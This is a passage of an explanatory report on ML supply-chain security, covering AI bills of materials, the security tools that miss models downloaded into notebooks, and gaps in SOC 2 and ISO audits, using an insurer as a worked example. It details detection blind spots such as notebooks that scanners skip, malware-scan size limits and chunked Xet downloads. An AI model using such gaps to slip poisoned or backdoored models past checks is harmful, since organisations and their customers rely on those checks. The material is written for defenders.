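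According to the memo, either an agreed list of fields or pressure from buyers could work alone, but relying on only one is risky. Without demand from buyers, experts may never finish the list, and suppliers may dismiss it as academic. If buyers demand AIBOMs before there is a list, each will ask for something different, and suppliers may resist the whole idea. The memo's draft law gives officials 540 days to agree on a list and another 180 to start writing it into contracts. It offers 21 fields as a starting point, 12 for datasets and nine for models, including the model's lineage.

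In the meantime, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their models, data and software. The inventory must let the supplier quickly work out whether a new vulnerability affects its product. The insurer could include this requirement in its next contract with a claims software vendor. The weakness, which the memo acknowledges, is that the buyer never sees the inventory and has to trust the vendor's answers.

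Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, but the memo includes no survey of suppliers or buyers, so its account of their motives is informed opinion. Its point about secrecy is still convincing, because disclosure burdens the supplier immediately while most of the benefit goes to its customers. The plan depends on contracts, so it would do little for free models on a public hub.

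### AIBOMs in incident response

Ngo considers risk management and incident response the most routine uses of AIBOMs. CISA expects organisations with SBOMs to respond much faster to a new vulnerability than those without. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, makes a similar claim for AIBOMs in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither agency gives measurements, but the reasoning is sound.

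If the insurer has 40 models and each has an AIBOM that names its base model, a search takes seconds and might find six that descend from the backdoored one. Without AIBOMs, somebody has to ask every team, including those whose original developers have left. The insurer also needs a record of where each model runs, because an entry like the sample above doesn't include it.

CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that, if a vulnerable component isn't listed, the recipient can conclude that the vulnerability doesn't affect them. Current AIBOMs do not support that conclusion. If someone discovers a poisoned dataset, a search will find only the models whose AIBOMs name it, and about 61% of the AIBOMs in the study named no dataset. An AIBOM also may not show which tools or outside data an AI agent connected to while running, because it describes what the system consists of.

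### Unverified claims and signed AIBOMs

The main objection to AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) is that they record what somebody claims. A publisher can forget to list a dataset, copy the licence from another model's entry or lie about the base model. A model's user can recompute a digest to check that they have the right file, but they have no comparable way to check which data the model was trained on.

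The usual safeguard is to sign the AIBOM, and both the G7 agencies and CISA include the author's signature among their minimum elements. Security Magazine recommends that companies block a vendor's AI product until its AIBOM is signed and has the minimum fields filled in. A signature gives the buyer a named author to hold responsible, but the signed claims can still be false. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate questions that its minimum elements do not cover.

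A signed AIBOM is more trustworthy if the training system produces it. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates and signs an AIBOM during training, recording the datasets, software environment and file hashes. To hide a dataset, a dishonest publisher would then have to tamper with the training system, which is harder than leaving a line out of a document. Other projects, such as Atlas, use protected hardware to make such tampering harder still.

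The insurer could use such a tool when it fine-tunes its own models. The AIBOM would reliably record the base model's digest and the letters used for training, but the insurer would still have to rely on the publisher for the base model's earlier history. The insurer should therefore note beside each field whether it measured the value, received it in a signed statement or copied it from a model card. The response team would then know which entries to check first during an incident.

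## Why security teams do not see data science tools

An AIBOM helps in an incident only if somebody knew about the model in the first place. At the insurer, a data scientist can start using a new model by running one line in a notebook:

```python
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("example-lab/letter-model")
```

The Transformers library looks up this (invented) name on Hugging Face, downloads the configuration and weights into a cache folder in the user's home directory, and loads the model into memory. The next time someone runs the line, the library reuses the cached files unless the publisher has changed them. The data scientist doesn't need an administrator's permission.

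A proxy that blocks unapproved models would stop this download. Without one, the insurer has to rely on its ordinary security tools to record the model.

### What six common tools record

The table describes a typical setup. Some products now do better.

| Tool | What it records about the download | Why it misses the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset inventory | The laptop or server and its installed programs | The model is a data file in a user's folder, and nobody has registered it |
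| Dependency scanner | Transformers, if a dependency file lists it | The model's name appears only as text in the code |
| Code scanner in the build pipeline | Often nothing | Some scanners skip notebooks, and many notebooks never enter the pipeline |
| Endpoint protection | Python opened a connection and wrote some large files | Python often does this, and the files match no known malware |
| Web proxy | A connection to Hugging Face and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, the model's name | The weights may be too large to scan, or arrive in compressed pieces |
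| Vulnerability scanner | The installed version of Transformers and its known flaws | Public lists of flaws cover software, so a malicious model normally has no entry |

### Models named only in the code

A dependency scanner identifies the outside software a project uses and checks it for known problems. GitHub finds this software mainly by reading manifest and lock files, which list the libraries a project needs. The 15 sources it supports include the Python package managers pip and Poetry, but no model hub. Semgrep's dependency scanner also relies on manifest and lock files.

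A scanner of this kind would report at most Transformers in the insurer's notebook. It might miss even that, because data scientists often install libraries from inside a notebook and never write a dependency file. GitHub also accepts dependency lists from other tools, so the insurer might be able to add its models that way, but it would first need a tool that can find them.

Reading more of a project's files would help only a little. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, examined 401 popular open-source projects that rely on downloaded models for their main functions:

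| Where the project names its models | Projects | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in source code | 236 | 58.9% |
| Some of them elsewhere | 80 | 20.0% |
| All of them elsewhere | 85 | 21.2% |

"Elsewhere" usually meant a README file written for people. Configuration files rarely listed the hub a model came from. Projects with several models were less likely to declare them all (13.5%) than projects with only one (29.5%). Only 47 projects (12%) specified a model's version, and they always did so in the code. Strangers read and use these public projects, so there is little reason to expect an insurer's private notebooks to be better documented.

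The code scanner is therefore the tool most likely to find the name, if it opens the file. A notebook has the extension `.ipynb` and stores its code in a larger document with results and charts. GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* lists `.py` as the only Python extension for CodeQL, the company's code scanner. GitLab's *Enhance SAST to scan Jupyter notebook files*, an undated feature request, describes the same problem in GitLab's scanner, which looked for `.py` files and never ran on notebooks. GitLab may have fixed this since.

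Other companies' scanners can already analyse notebooks, including Sonar's SonarQube Cloud and the scanner described in OpenText's *Analyzing Python and Jupyter Notebooks*. A company with an older scanner can convert its notebooks to `.py` files before scanning them.

The scanner also needs a rule about models, since most of its rules look for programming mistakes. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, has had one since version 1.8.6. The rule, *B615*, flags code that downloads from Hugging Face without specifying an exact commit. It would flag the insurer's line even if the data scientist added a movable tag such as "v1.0.0". The documented examples do not include `pipeline`, another common command for loading models, so the insurer should test whether its version catches that.

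Bandit's rule is an easy way to find model names that nobody has registered. It can't show whether the insurer approved the model, and it would pass a malicious model pinned to an exact commit.

### Downloads in pieces

A web proxy that decrypts traffic can record the model's name, which appears in the library's first requests. Without decryption, the proxy logs only a connection to Hugging Face and the amount of data transferred.

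Inspecting the weights is harder because security products limit the size of the files they scan. Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing* gives a limit of 250 MB for malware scanning. Akamai's *Payload analysis* describes a service that can scan files between 5 MB and 2 GB, but only after the user has downloaded them. A 20 GB weight file exceeds both limits.

The administrator decides what happens to a file the proxy can't scan. Zscaler's *Configuring Security Exceptions for the Malware Protection Policy* describes a choice between allowing and blocking it. Netskope has an optional setting for large files that adds a third choice, which is to allow the file but raise an alert. Blocking would stop most model downloads, and the data science team would soon ask for an exemption. The alert is a reasonable compromise if somebody reads it, because it at least shows that a large file arrived.

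Hugging Face's newer transfer system, Xet, creates a different difficulty because it sends files in pieces. Each transfer may be small enough to scan, but the proxy would have to repeat the whole reconstruction to examine the model. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* explains that the user's machine first requests instructions for rebuilding a file, then downloads ranges of data from larger blocks, decompresses them and joins the pieces in order. The machine downloads a repeated piece only once. The web addresses of the blocks expire quickly and contain a hash instead of a file name.

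Hugging Face has also changed the names of its download servers. According to *Download via Xet*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, the company introduced two new names in April 2025 and a list for firewall administrators in July 2026. If the insurer counts its model downloads by traffic to the old names, its figures will be too low.

### Files on laptops and servers

Endpoint protection is security software on laptops and servers that looks for malware and suspicious programs. When the data scientist runs the line, this software can record that Python connected to the internet and wrote several large files. Data scientists download ordinary datasets this way all day, so an alert for every download would be useless. The software could react if the model started PowerShell or read a password file, but a model that only sorts letters does nothing the software would report.

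Copying the model to shared storage doesn't guarantee a scan either. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan* gives 2 GB as the default file size limit for virus scanning on the company's storage systems. The system releases larger files to users unscanned, even if the administrator has made scanning mandatory. That administrator could easily assume that the scans cover the model's weights.

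### Warnings that stay on the hub

A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with public lists of flaws, each identified by a CVE number. These numbers are assigned to software such as Transformers, not to the models it loads. Kemerer (2026), for example, describes CVE-2026-80047, a flaw in how Transformers handles code from untrusted repositories, and advises users to inspect or clear the folder where the library keeps downloaded code. The insurer could use a scanner to find which machines have an affected version, but someone would still have to look in the folder.

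Warnings about a model itself appear mainly on its Hugging Face page, which the data scientist may never open because the library needs only the model's name. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. It found 3,757 of them, mentioned 21,313 times in 5,040 repositories. One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories. Some of those projects also distribute packages, mostly container images, so a company could install software that refers to a flagged model even if none of its data scientists chose that model.

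These figures show that warnings often fail to reach the code, but they don't show how many people are at risk. A flagged model may be harmless, as Qin and colleagues found with the "unsafe" files they inspected, and a model's name in a repository doesn't prove that anyone runs the code. The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing its own software.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files to find how developers most commonly use the flagged models. Developers often put the model's name directly in the loading command, as in the insurer's notebook. Sometimes they store it in a variable first or pass it through another function. None of the common patterns included a check of the model's origin or contents, and some of the code explicitly allowed the repository's own programs to run. The method looks for frequent patterns, so it could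 have missed a check that only a few projects make.

### Why data science escapes the usual checks

Companies often don't apply the security tools they have to data science, so better tools would solve only part of the problem. Security checks usually happen during the release process, when a developer submits code, a pipeline scans it, and somebody approves it for production. The insurer's data scientist may work with a model for months before there is anything to release. By then the model has run on a laptop and a shared server, and copies may be in several caches. The pipeline eventually scans the program that serves the model, but the model itself arrives as a finished folder.

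Even a review at every release might pay little attention to models, because they change less often than libraries. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects and found model changes in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about one in seven. Library changes were three times as frequent. Developers tended to add models late in a project and keep the old ones, and sometimes added a model only to test another. Developers documented model changes less routinely than library changes, but were more likely to give a reason when they did. After several releases with few model changes, a security team could easily conclude that it had nothing to review, even as the number of models slowly grew.

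Companies also treat notebooks as experiments. This makes sense for code quality, since reviewing every version of a chart isn't worthwhile, but it makes less sense for security, since an experimental notebook may have real customer data loaded. Some notebooks also become permanent. If a colleague finds the results useful and schedules the notebook to run every Monday, the insurer has a production system that never went through a release process.

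Security teams can also miss data science tools because different departments manage the machines that run them. At the insurer, the IT department might manage the laptops, the data science team the GPU server, and the marketing department a cloud account it pays for by card. The security team may have its software only on the laptops. The data science team may have refused to install it on the GPU server for fear of slowing down long training jobs, and the security team may not know the cloud account exists.

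SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at Wiz want companies to apply the same inventory and access checks to AI as to other cloud systems. They argue that an innovation team can't govern AI alone, because ownership is spread across the company and some AI comes built into other software. Wiz sells cloud security tools, so it benefits from this advice, but it fits the insurer's situation well.

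Lack of training makes this worse. A security analyst who has never used a notebook may read `from_pretrained` as a harmless setting and not realise that it downloads several gigabytes from a stranger. A data scientist may assume that the company's scanners cover everything on the laptop. Both would benefit from spending an hour together, running a `from_pretrained` call on a test machine and then checking each security tool for any trace of the model.

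These organisational causes are plausible and fit the studies of public code, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the tools' limits. Product documentation can show which files a scanner reads, but not how often a company leaves its GPU server out of the scan.

### What practitioners think is safe

Data scientists are also less likely to involve the security team if they believe a setting has already dealt with the danger. Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested this in a survey, without telling participants it was about security. They showed people short scripts that loaded a shared model and asked how comfortable they would feel running each one, from 1 to 10. The results cover only the 53 people, out of 62 who completed the survey, who had loaded or shared models before.

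| Script | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

Keras's "safe mode" setting reassured people more than PyTorch's "weights only" setting, although researchers have repeatedly found ways around safe mode. The name may be part of the reason, since "safe mode" sounds safer than "weights only", which describes what the file should contain. People may also have disliked that the PyTorch option requires them to supply the model's code separately. Four of the eight people who still worried about code with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists.

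The result for PyTorch with the protection off is more worrying. Almost half the respondents did not list code execution as a concern, even though the script could have run any code in the file.

Hubs that scan files had a similar effect: 73.6% of the group said these would make them more comfortable.

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact with professionals, so they call the results indicative, not representative. Nine of the 53 participants worked mainly in cybersecurity, which probably made the group more cautious than a typical data science team. The differences between the settings are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000000003 for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch, in a test that compared each person's two answers). But each person rated scripts that differed in only one setting, which may have drawn attention to it. The survey also measured comfort,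 and people who say they feel uneasy may still load the model when they have a deadline.

### How many organisations keep an inventory

Company surveys produce very different figures because they measure different things. According to IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), 60% of organisations keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audit or recertify their AI inventory. Only 21% have a dedicated inventory of non-human identities (the accounts and tokens that programs use), which an insurer would need to work out what a malicious model could have reached.

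Larridin surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 38% said they had a complete inventory of the AI applications in use. In the same survey, 58.2% named unclear or fragmented ownership as their main obstacle to measuring how well AI performs. Larridin sells software for measuring AI use, so it has an interest in finding that companies lack this information.

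The two results are compatible, since a company can have a register it knows is incomplete. But both surveys counted tools or applications, not models. A company could list ChatGPT, Copilot and its claims software, count itself among the 60%, and have no record of the models in its data scientists' caches. It could also list the letter-sorting tool without naming the model it uses.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 with a published method appears to ask companies whether they keep an inventory of downloaded models. The best published evidence comes from studies of open-source code. Yasmin and colleagues found that about a fifth of projects listed all their models somewhere outside the code. That figure doesn't apply directly to companies, because some have a registry, but it suggests that such a list rarely comes about without deliberate effort.

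### Products that have begun to cover models

Security companies have started to close the gap. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a feature that lists a company's AI models and scans them weekly for malware, unsafe operations and exposed passwords. The feature supports many formats, including pickle, safetensors and GGUF. But it covers only models registered in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for building models, so it would miss the model in the data scientist's cache. It also can't scan files larger than 10 GB or workspaces that use a private link, which keeps traffic off the public internet.

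Microsoft offers a preview feature that finds AI agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot on laptops. Writing in June, Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, expected the finished version in the second half of the year. The preview can report that a laptop has Ollama Desktop, a program for running models locally, which would tell the security team where to look, but it does not list the models inside Ollama. The preview also works only on Windows, while GPU servers usually run Linux.

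Cisco says its endpoint protection now automatically blocks known malicious files from Hugging Face, with no extra setup for existing customers. It says its web gateway can also refuse downloads from repositories that Cisco considers risky, and block models whose licences the customer does not accept. However, blocking bad models doesn't give the insurer a list of the models that are not blocked.

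The insurer can begin that list without buying anything. Hugging Face's software names each model's cache folder after the publisher and the model, so a weekly script could collect the names from every laptop and server the security team can reach. The script would miss models that someone had renamed, copied to another folder or loaded through a program with its own storage, such as Ollama. It would also miss machines the security team doesn't know about, so the insurer should first ask its finance department for a list of cloud accounts and GPU purchases.

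## What current audits cover and what they miss

The insurer could pass a security audit without anyone asking about the models in its data scientists' caches. An auditor examines the systems that management has placed in scope and compares their controls with agreed criteria. If management leaves out the data science servers and lists no controls for models, even a careful auditor could finish without checking any models.

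Suppose the insurer also handles claims for smaller insurers, which want evidence that it protects their data. It hires an accounting firm for a SOC 2 examination, which goes roughly like this:

1. Management describes the claims service, including its software, staff and data, and asserts that its controls meet the criteria.
2. Management names the controls it relies on for each criterion, such as antivirus software on every laptop.
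3. The auditor judges whether these controls would be enough and decides how to test them. To test the approval of software changes, the auditor asks for a list of every change in the period (the population) and checks a sample.
4. The auditor writes a report with an opinion, the tests and any exceptions, meaning cases where a control did not work as described.

A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that the opinion applies only to the controls in scope during that period and does not guarantee that the company has no security problems.

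Sampling works well for common failures. If the insurer recorded 200 changes and the auditor checks 25, a single unapproved change has a one in eight chance of being in the sample. If ten changes lacked approval, the auditor would find at least one about 75% of the time. But if somebody replaced a model without recording the change, even checking all 200 records would not find it.

### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

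The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria for SOC 2. A SOC 2 examination considers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Three of the security criteria matter most for ML components. CC6.8 requires controls that prevent or detect unauthorised and malicious software. CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. CC9.2 requires it to assess and manage the risks from vendors and business partners.

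A pickle file that steals passwords is clearly malicious software under CC6.8. But the insurer can name endpoint protection as its control, and the auditor will then check that it is switched on and up to date on a sample of laptops. Every laptop could pass even though the product does not recognise malicious models.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that meets it receives a certificate. According to Control Institute's *Audit Criteria*, auditors compare the company with clauses 4 to 10 of the standard and with the controls it has selected from Annex A. Annex A has 93 controls. The company can exclude any of them if it can justify doing so, and it records its selection in a Statement of Applicability. Controls 5.19 to 5.22 cover suppliers, 8.32 covers changes and 8.7 covers malware.

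A companion document, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on these controls. For technology suppliers, it suggests using hashes or digital signatures to confirm that a component is genuine and unaltered. This is close to weight verification, but auditors certify companies against ISO 27001, not ISO 27002, so a company may choose another method.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. Its Annex A has 38 controls on subjects such as impact assessments, data quality and the roles of suppliers. Control A.10.3 requires a company to ensure that its suppliers' products and services fit its own approach to responsible AI. Clause 8.1 requires the company to control planned changes and review the effects of unplanned ones. The annex has no control against malware, presumably because ISO 27001 already has one. An auditor working from ISO 42001 would probably ask more about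 the letters used to train the insurer's model than about the format of its weights.

The table shows how each standard treats the four main controls. "If chosen" means the auditor tests the measure only when the company has adopted it as one of its controls. Brackets show the closest general requirement.

| Criterion | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated registry | If chosen (CC8.1, changes) | If chosen (8.19, installing software) | If chosen (A.4.2, records of AI resources) |
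| Weight verification | If chosen (CC6.8, unauthorised software) | If chosen (5.21, technology supply chain) | If chosen (A.10.3, suppliers) |
| Format rules | If chosen (CC6.8, malicious software) | If chosen (8.7, malicious software) | If chosen (no close requirement) |
| Isolation | If chosen (CC6.1, access) | Explicit for separating development, testing and production, unless excluded (8.31); if chosen for unfamiliar models | If chosen (A.4.5, computing resources) |

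A company can add its own control under any of these standards and have it audited, so no entry reads "not at all". The ISO 27001 control on separating environments is the only one that comes close to an explicit test, but a company can satisfy it and still let data scientists load any model in the development environment.

### Gaps that rules and research document

The gap left by the choice of scope is the easiest to document because the rules allow it. AICPA & CIMA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) describes criteria that can be applied to a whole company or to a single subsidiary or division. The insurer could define its system as the claims platform and leave out the GPU server where data scientists try out models. A model trained on that server would enter the audited system only when engineers deployed it, and the auditor might see only the deployment ticket.

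Leaving a research server outside the audit boundary is reasonable if it holds no customer data and supplies nothing to production, but much harder to defend if it holds real letters from the insurer's customers, because the insurer's confidentiality promises apply there too. An auditor can challenge the exclusion only if they know the server exists. It is unclear how often companies exclude such servers, because SOC 2 reports go to customers and other selected readers, so researchers cannot easily collect a large sample.

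Inventories that omit models are the most researched gap, and the research includes a study of open-source projects by Yasmin and colleagues. Audits can make an incomplete inventory look complete. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* notes that the AICPA's 2022 revisions emphasise a comprehensive inventory of hardware. The insurer could have a perfect list of its servers, and an auditor who sampled from it would confirm that each server exists and has an owner without learning which models are on it.

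Change records have a similar weakness, because a model can change without one. Most companies create these records through their process for changing code, in which a developer submits a change, a colleague approves it and the system keeps a ticket. The insurer might have a job that retrains its letter-sorting model every month on new letters and overwrites the old file. The code stays the same, so nobody opens a ticket, even though the model may now sort letters differently. Somebody with access to the storage could also replace the file by hand, or the publisher could update a model that the insurer hasn't pinned to a specific version.

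CC8.1 covers changes to data as well as software, so an auditor could reasonably treat each retraining as a change that needs approval. Wolf & Company also interprets the 2022 revisions to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. A data scientist who trains, evaluates and deploys a model alone would break that rule, but the auditor would find the problem only if the retraining appeared in the list of changes from which the audit sample is drawn. The best evidence that such changes go unrecorded comes from Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study of open-source projects rather than companies.

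Supplier reviews can leave out the model because SOC 2's carve-out method lets a vendor exclude its own suppliers' controls from its report. Suppose the insurer buys claims software that sends text to another company's language model. The software vendor's report might describe the model provider as a "subservice organisation" and exclude its controls. The insurer files the report as evidence that it has reviewed the vendor, and the insurer's auditor confirms that the report is on file, so all three parties have followed the rules without examining the model.

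The report has to disclose the exclusion, so a careful reviewer would notice it and ask for the model provider's report as well. The reviewer would also check the list of controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. A free model from a public hub usually comes with no report and no contract, so the insurer's supplier process may never start.

### Gaps that auditors and consultants report

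Other claims about audits come from firms describing their own engagements. The firms may well be right, but they publish no counts, and many sell services to address the problem.

A partner at the audit firm Linford & Co has seen companies list their cloud provider and payment processor as subservice organisations but overlook the provider of the model behind their main analytics. This leaves out more than a carve-out does, because the report doesn't mention the provider at all. The firm also warns that a provider can retrain or withdraw a model without any change process that its customers can see.

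Linford & Co describes audits that uncovered "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. The company's risk assessment listed the approved tools, but testing showed that employees had been sending confidential client data to consumer AI products. So an ordinary audit can find AI that management left out. As a warning sign, the firm suggests a bill for three times as many tokens as the documented uses should need. This could work for online services, but a model that a data scientist downloads and runs on the company's own server produces no token bill.

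Lack of expertise is the hardest gap to measure. An auditor who has never heard of pickle will probably accept antivirus software as sufficient control for model files, and one who doesn't know that models need retraining won't ask for the retraining records. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the audit team's competence among the main considerations when an examination involves AI. This suggests that large firms take the issue seriously, but it doesn't show how many auditors lack the knowledge. Professional standards already require a competent team and allow it to bring in a specialist. There appears to be no published test in which auditors had to spot an unsafe model.

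Competition on price could make the problem worse. In Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*, accountants warn that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help the accountants who check other firms' work identify risks in SOC 2 engagements, according to the same journal. A firm that promises a fast and easy report has little reason to spend a day checking what is in a model cache. However, the concern applies to SOC 2 work in general, and nobody has shown that it affects AI systems more than others.

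### What auditors request

Linford & Co recommends five controls that an auditor can test:

- an inventory of AI vendors and tools, with an owner for each
- a record of what would break if each tool disappeared
- a fallback plan that the company has actually tried
- alerts when results move outside a set range, with evidence that somebody responded
- monitoring of providers' announcements for new versions, withdrawn features and policy changes

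These measures would help the insurer if a provider went out of business but would do little against a tampered file. The firm's two main examples are about losing access to a tool. In March 2026 OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora, and the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so contractors that used Claude had to decide whether they could continue. The SOC 2 criteria encourage this focus on losing access. CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* describes CC9, the series that includes vendor risk, as covering business disruptions as well as vendors and partners.

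MLflow's *SOC 2 for LLM Apps* gives a longer list, with nine kinds of evidence that auditors supposedly sample first. The first is a model registry with a timestamp, an approver and a deployment record for every version. The list also includes a log of each request to the model, alerts for declining quality, proof that the company has tested rolling back to an earlier version, and contracts that prohibit vendors from training on the company's data. The list is weak evidence of what auditors do, because MLflow makes a model registry and takes much of its evidence about auditors from another website, Soc2auditors.

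The insurer would still find the list useful, because the version history would expose a monthly retraining that nobody approved. MLflow suggests cryptographic hashes to prove that nobody has altered the logs, but not to check the model's weights. The list omits file formats and the code that loads models. For vendors, it accepts the provider's own SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report as evidence, so the problem of carve-outs remains.

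MLflow suggests allowing 8 to 16 weeks to fix known weaknesses before a Type 2 audit period begins, and this advice applies to any new control. A Type 2 auditor needs to see a control working over a period, so one introduced late produces weaker evidence than one that ran throughout. If the insurer's audit period ends in December, a registry it opened in November would give the auditor only a few approvals to sample.

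### Whether audits need new criteria

Auditors who think the present SOC 2 criteria are sufficient have a good argument. Linford & Co writes that the criteria "do not need to change" and that companies only have to apply them with AI in mind. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* also recommends bringing AI risks into the existing framework. The AICPA designed the criteria to be general. AICPA & CIMA's *Mapping* (2023) calls them "outcome-based" and says auditors use them to evaluate whether controls give reasonable assurance of meeting management's objectives.

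An auditor who knows about malicious pickle files can therefore already cite CC6.8 and ask how the insurer stops them. If the insurer relies only on an antivirus product that doesn't inspect models, the auditor can conclude that the control's design is inadequate. ISO 27001 allows a similar challenge, because it requires a company to choose controls according to its risks. General criteria also last longer than specific ones. A ban on pickle files, for example, would not have covered the chat templates that attackers used in November 2026.

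This view is largely right about the rules, but it blames companies for choosing narrow scopes and auditors for not asking about models, which expects a lot of auditors. A company can object if an auditor demands a control that neither the criteria nor common practice mentions, and a competing audit firm may not require it. Two companies can also both receive a clean opinion on malicious software when one checks every model file and the other checks none. Only a customer who reads the list of controls and tests can see the difference.

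The AICPA has taken a position between these views. On 28 October 2026, it announced a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Umesh reports that the draft combines overlapping criteria and adds "points of focus" on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them early. As of December 2026, none of the proposed AI material is in force.

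A point of focus is weaker than a criterion. It describes something a company and its auditor should consider when deciding whether a criterion is met. Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the 2022 update left the criteria themselves unchanged, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* adds that a company does not need a control for every point. Wolf & Company therefore overstated the effect of the 2022 points of focus when it wrote that they "introduce new control requirements".

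If the AICPA keeps that approach, the insurer could consider data poisoning, decide that its existing controls are enough and still receive a clean opinion. The new points would mainly give the auditor a reason to raise the subject and make it awkward for management to have no answer. Umesh's list doesn't include curated registries, signed weights or file formats, so auditors will still need a more detailed source for those, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

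The AICPA is also revising its rules for how management describes the system in a SOC 2 report, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November. This second draft could matter more for models than the first because management sets the boundaries of the audit in that description, and better criteria would not help an auditor examine a server it leaves out.

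Another option is a separate AI certificate, offered jointly by the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, so a buyer should ask who runs the tests and who profits when a company passes. The certificate might cover a model's behaviour in more detail than SOC 2 does, but an insurer would still have to find out whether it covers downloaded files.

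### The end of mandatory US supplier attestations

The AICPA plans to add detail to its criteria, while the US government has dropped a uniform requirement for its software suppliers. From 2022, memorandum M-22-18 required federal agencies to obtain a signed self-attestation from a software producer before using certain products. The producer declared on a standard CISA form that it followed secure development practices, and no auditor had to check the declaration.

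On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office rescinded that memorandum and a companion one, M-23-16. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that each agency can now set requirements to suit its own risks.

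The change ended the requirement to collect the form, but the form remains available. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) calls the earlier material a discretionary resource that agencies may continue to use. SC Media's opinion piece *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* describes it as odd that the government abolished the policy but still endorses its tools. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may also write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials on request. Vought says that for cloud services, this bill should describe the software running in production.

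The loss for ML components is small because the form covered software development in general and had no questions on model weights, serialization formats or training data. Software that agencies obtained free of charge was exempt, so a model from a public hub would normally have needed no attestation. The new memorandum does not mention AI either, but it lists NIST's Secure Software Development Framework as an option, and an agency could add tasks from the framework's AI profile, SP 800-218A, to its contracts.

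The change may affect suppliers more. A vendor used to prepare a single statement for all agencies, and a private customer such as the insurer could ask for a copy. Now each agency may ask different questions or none, so the insurer has less reason to expect a current statement. To find out whether a vendor checks the models inside its product, the insurer has to put the question in the contract and ask for evidence, such as the digest of the model in production and the record of who approved it.

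## How an auditor can test the controls

An auditor should collect evidence and also repeat the check independently, because a record can be wrong or out of date. The table restates each of the four controls as a rule that an auditor can check this way, assuming the insurer has adopted that rule.

| Control | Statement to check | Evidence to collect | Independent check | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
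| Curated registry | Staff use only the model versions in the registry | Registry, approval records, download logs | Compare the logs with the registry; try to download an unapproved model | An unlisted model in use, or a download that succeeds |
| Weight verification | Production servers load only files that match the approved digests | Signed manifests, logs of checks at loading | Recompute the digests; try to start a server with an altered model | A mismatch, an extra file, or a server that starts |
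| Format rules | Banned formats load only under a written exception | List of model files, exceptions, library versions | Try to load a harmless pickle file in a test environment | The file loads |
| Isolation | The machine for first loading cannot reach the internet, internal systems or passwords | Firewall rules, account permissions | Try to reach each of them from inside that machine | Any attempt succeeds |

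### Is the registry complete?

Suppose the insurer's registry lists 400 models. The auditor gets a year of proxy logs from the network team and finds that staff downloaded 520 distinct models. Even if all 400 registered models are among them, 120 are missing from the registry.

The true number may be higher. If the insurer trained 60 of the 400 models in the registry itself, those 60 never appear in the download log, so at most 340 of the downloaded models can be in the registry and at least 180 are outside it. The auditor should compare the two lists name by name, because lists with equal totals could still contain different models. The commit identifiers also have to match, because the registry approves specific versions.

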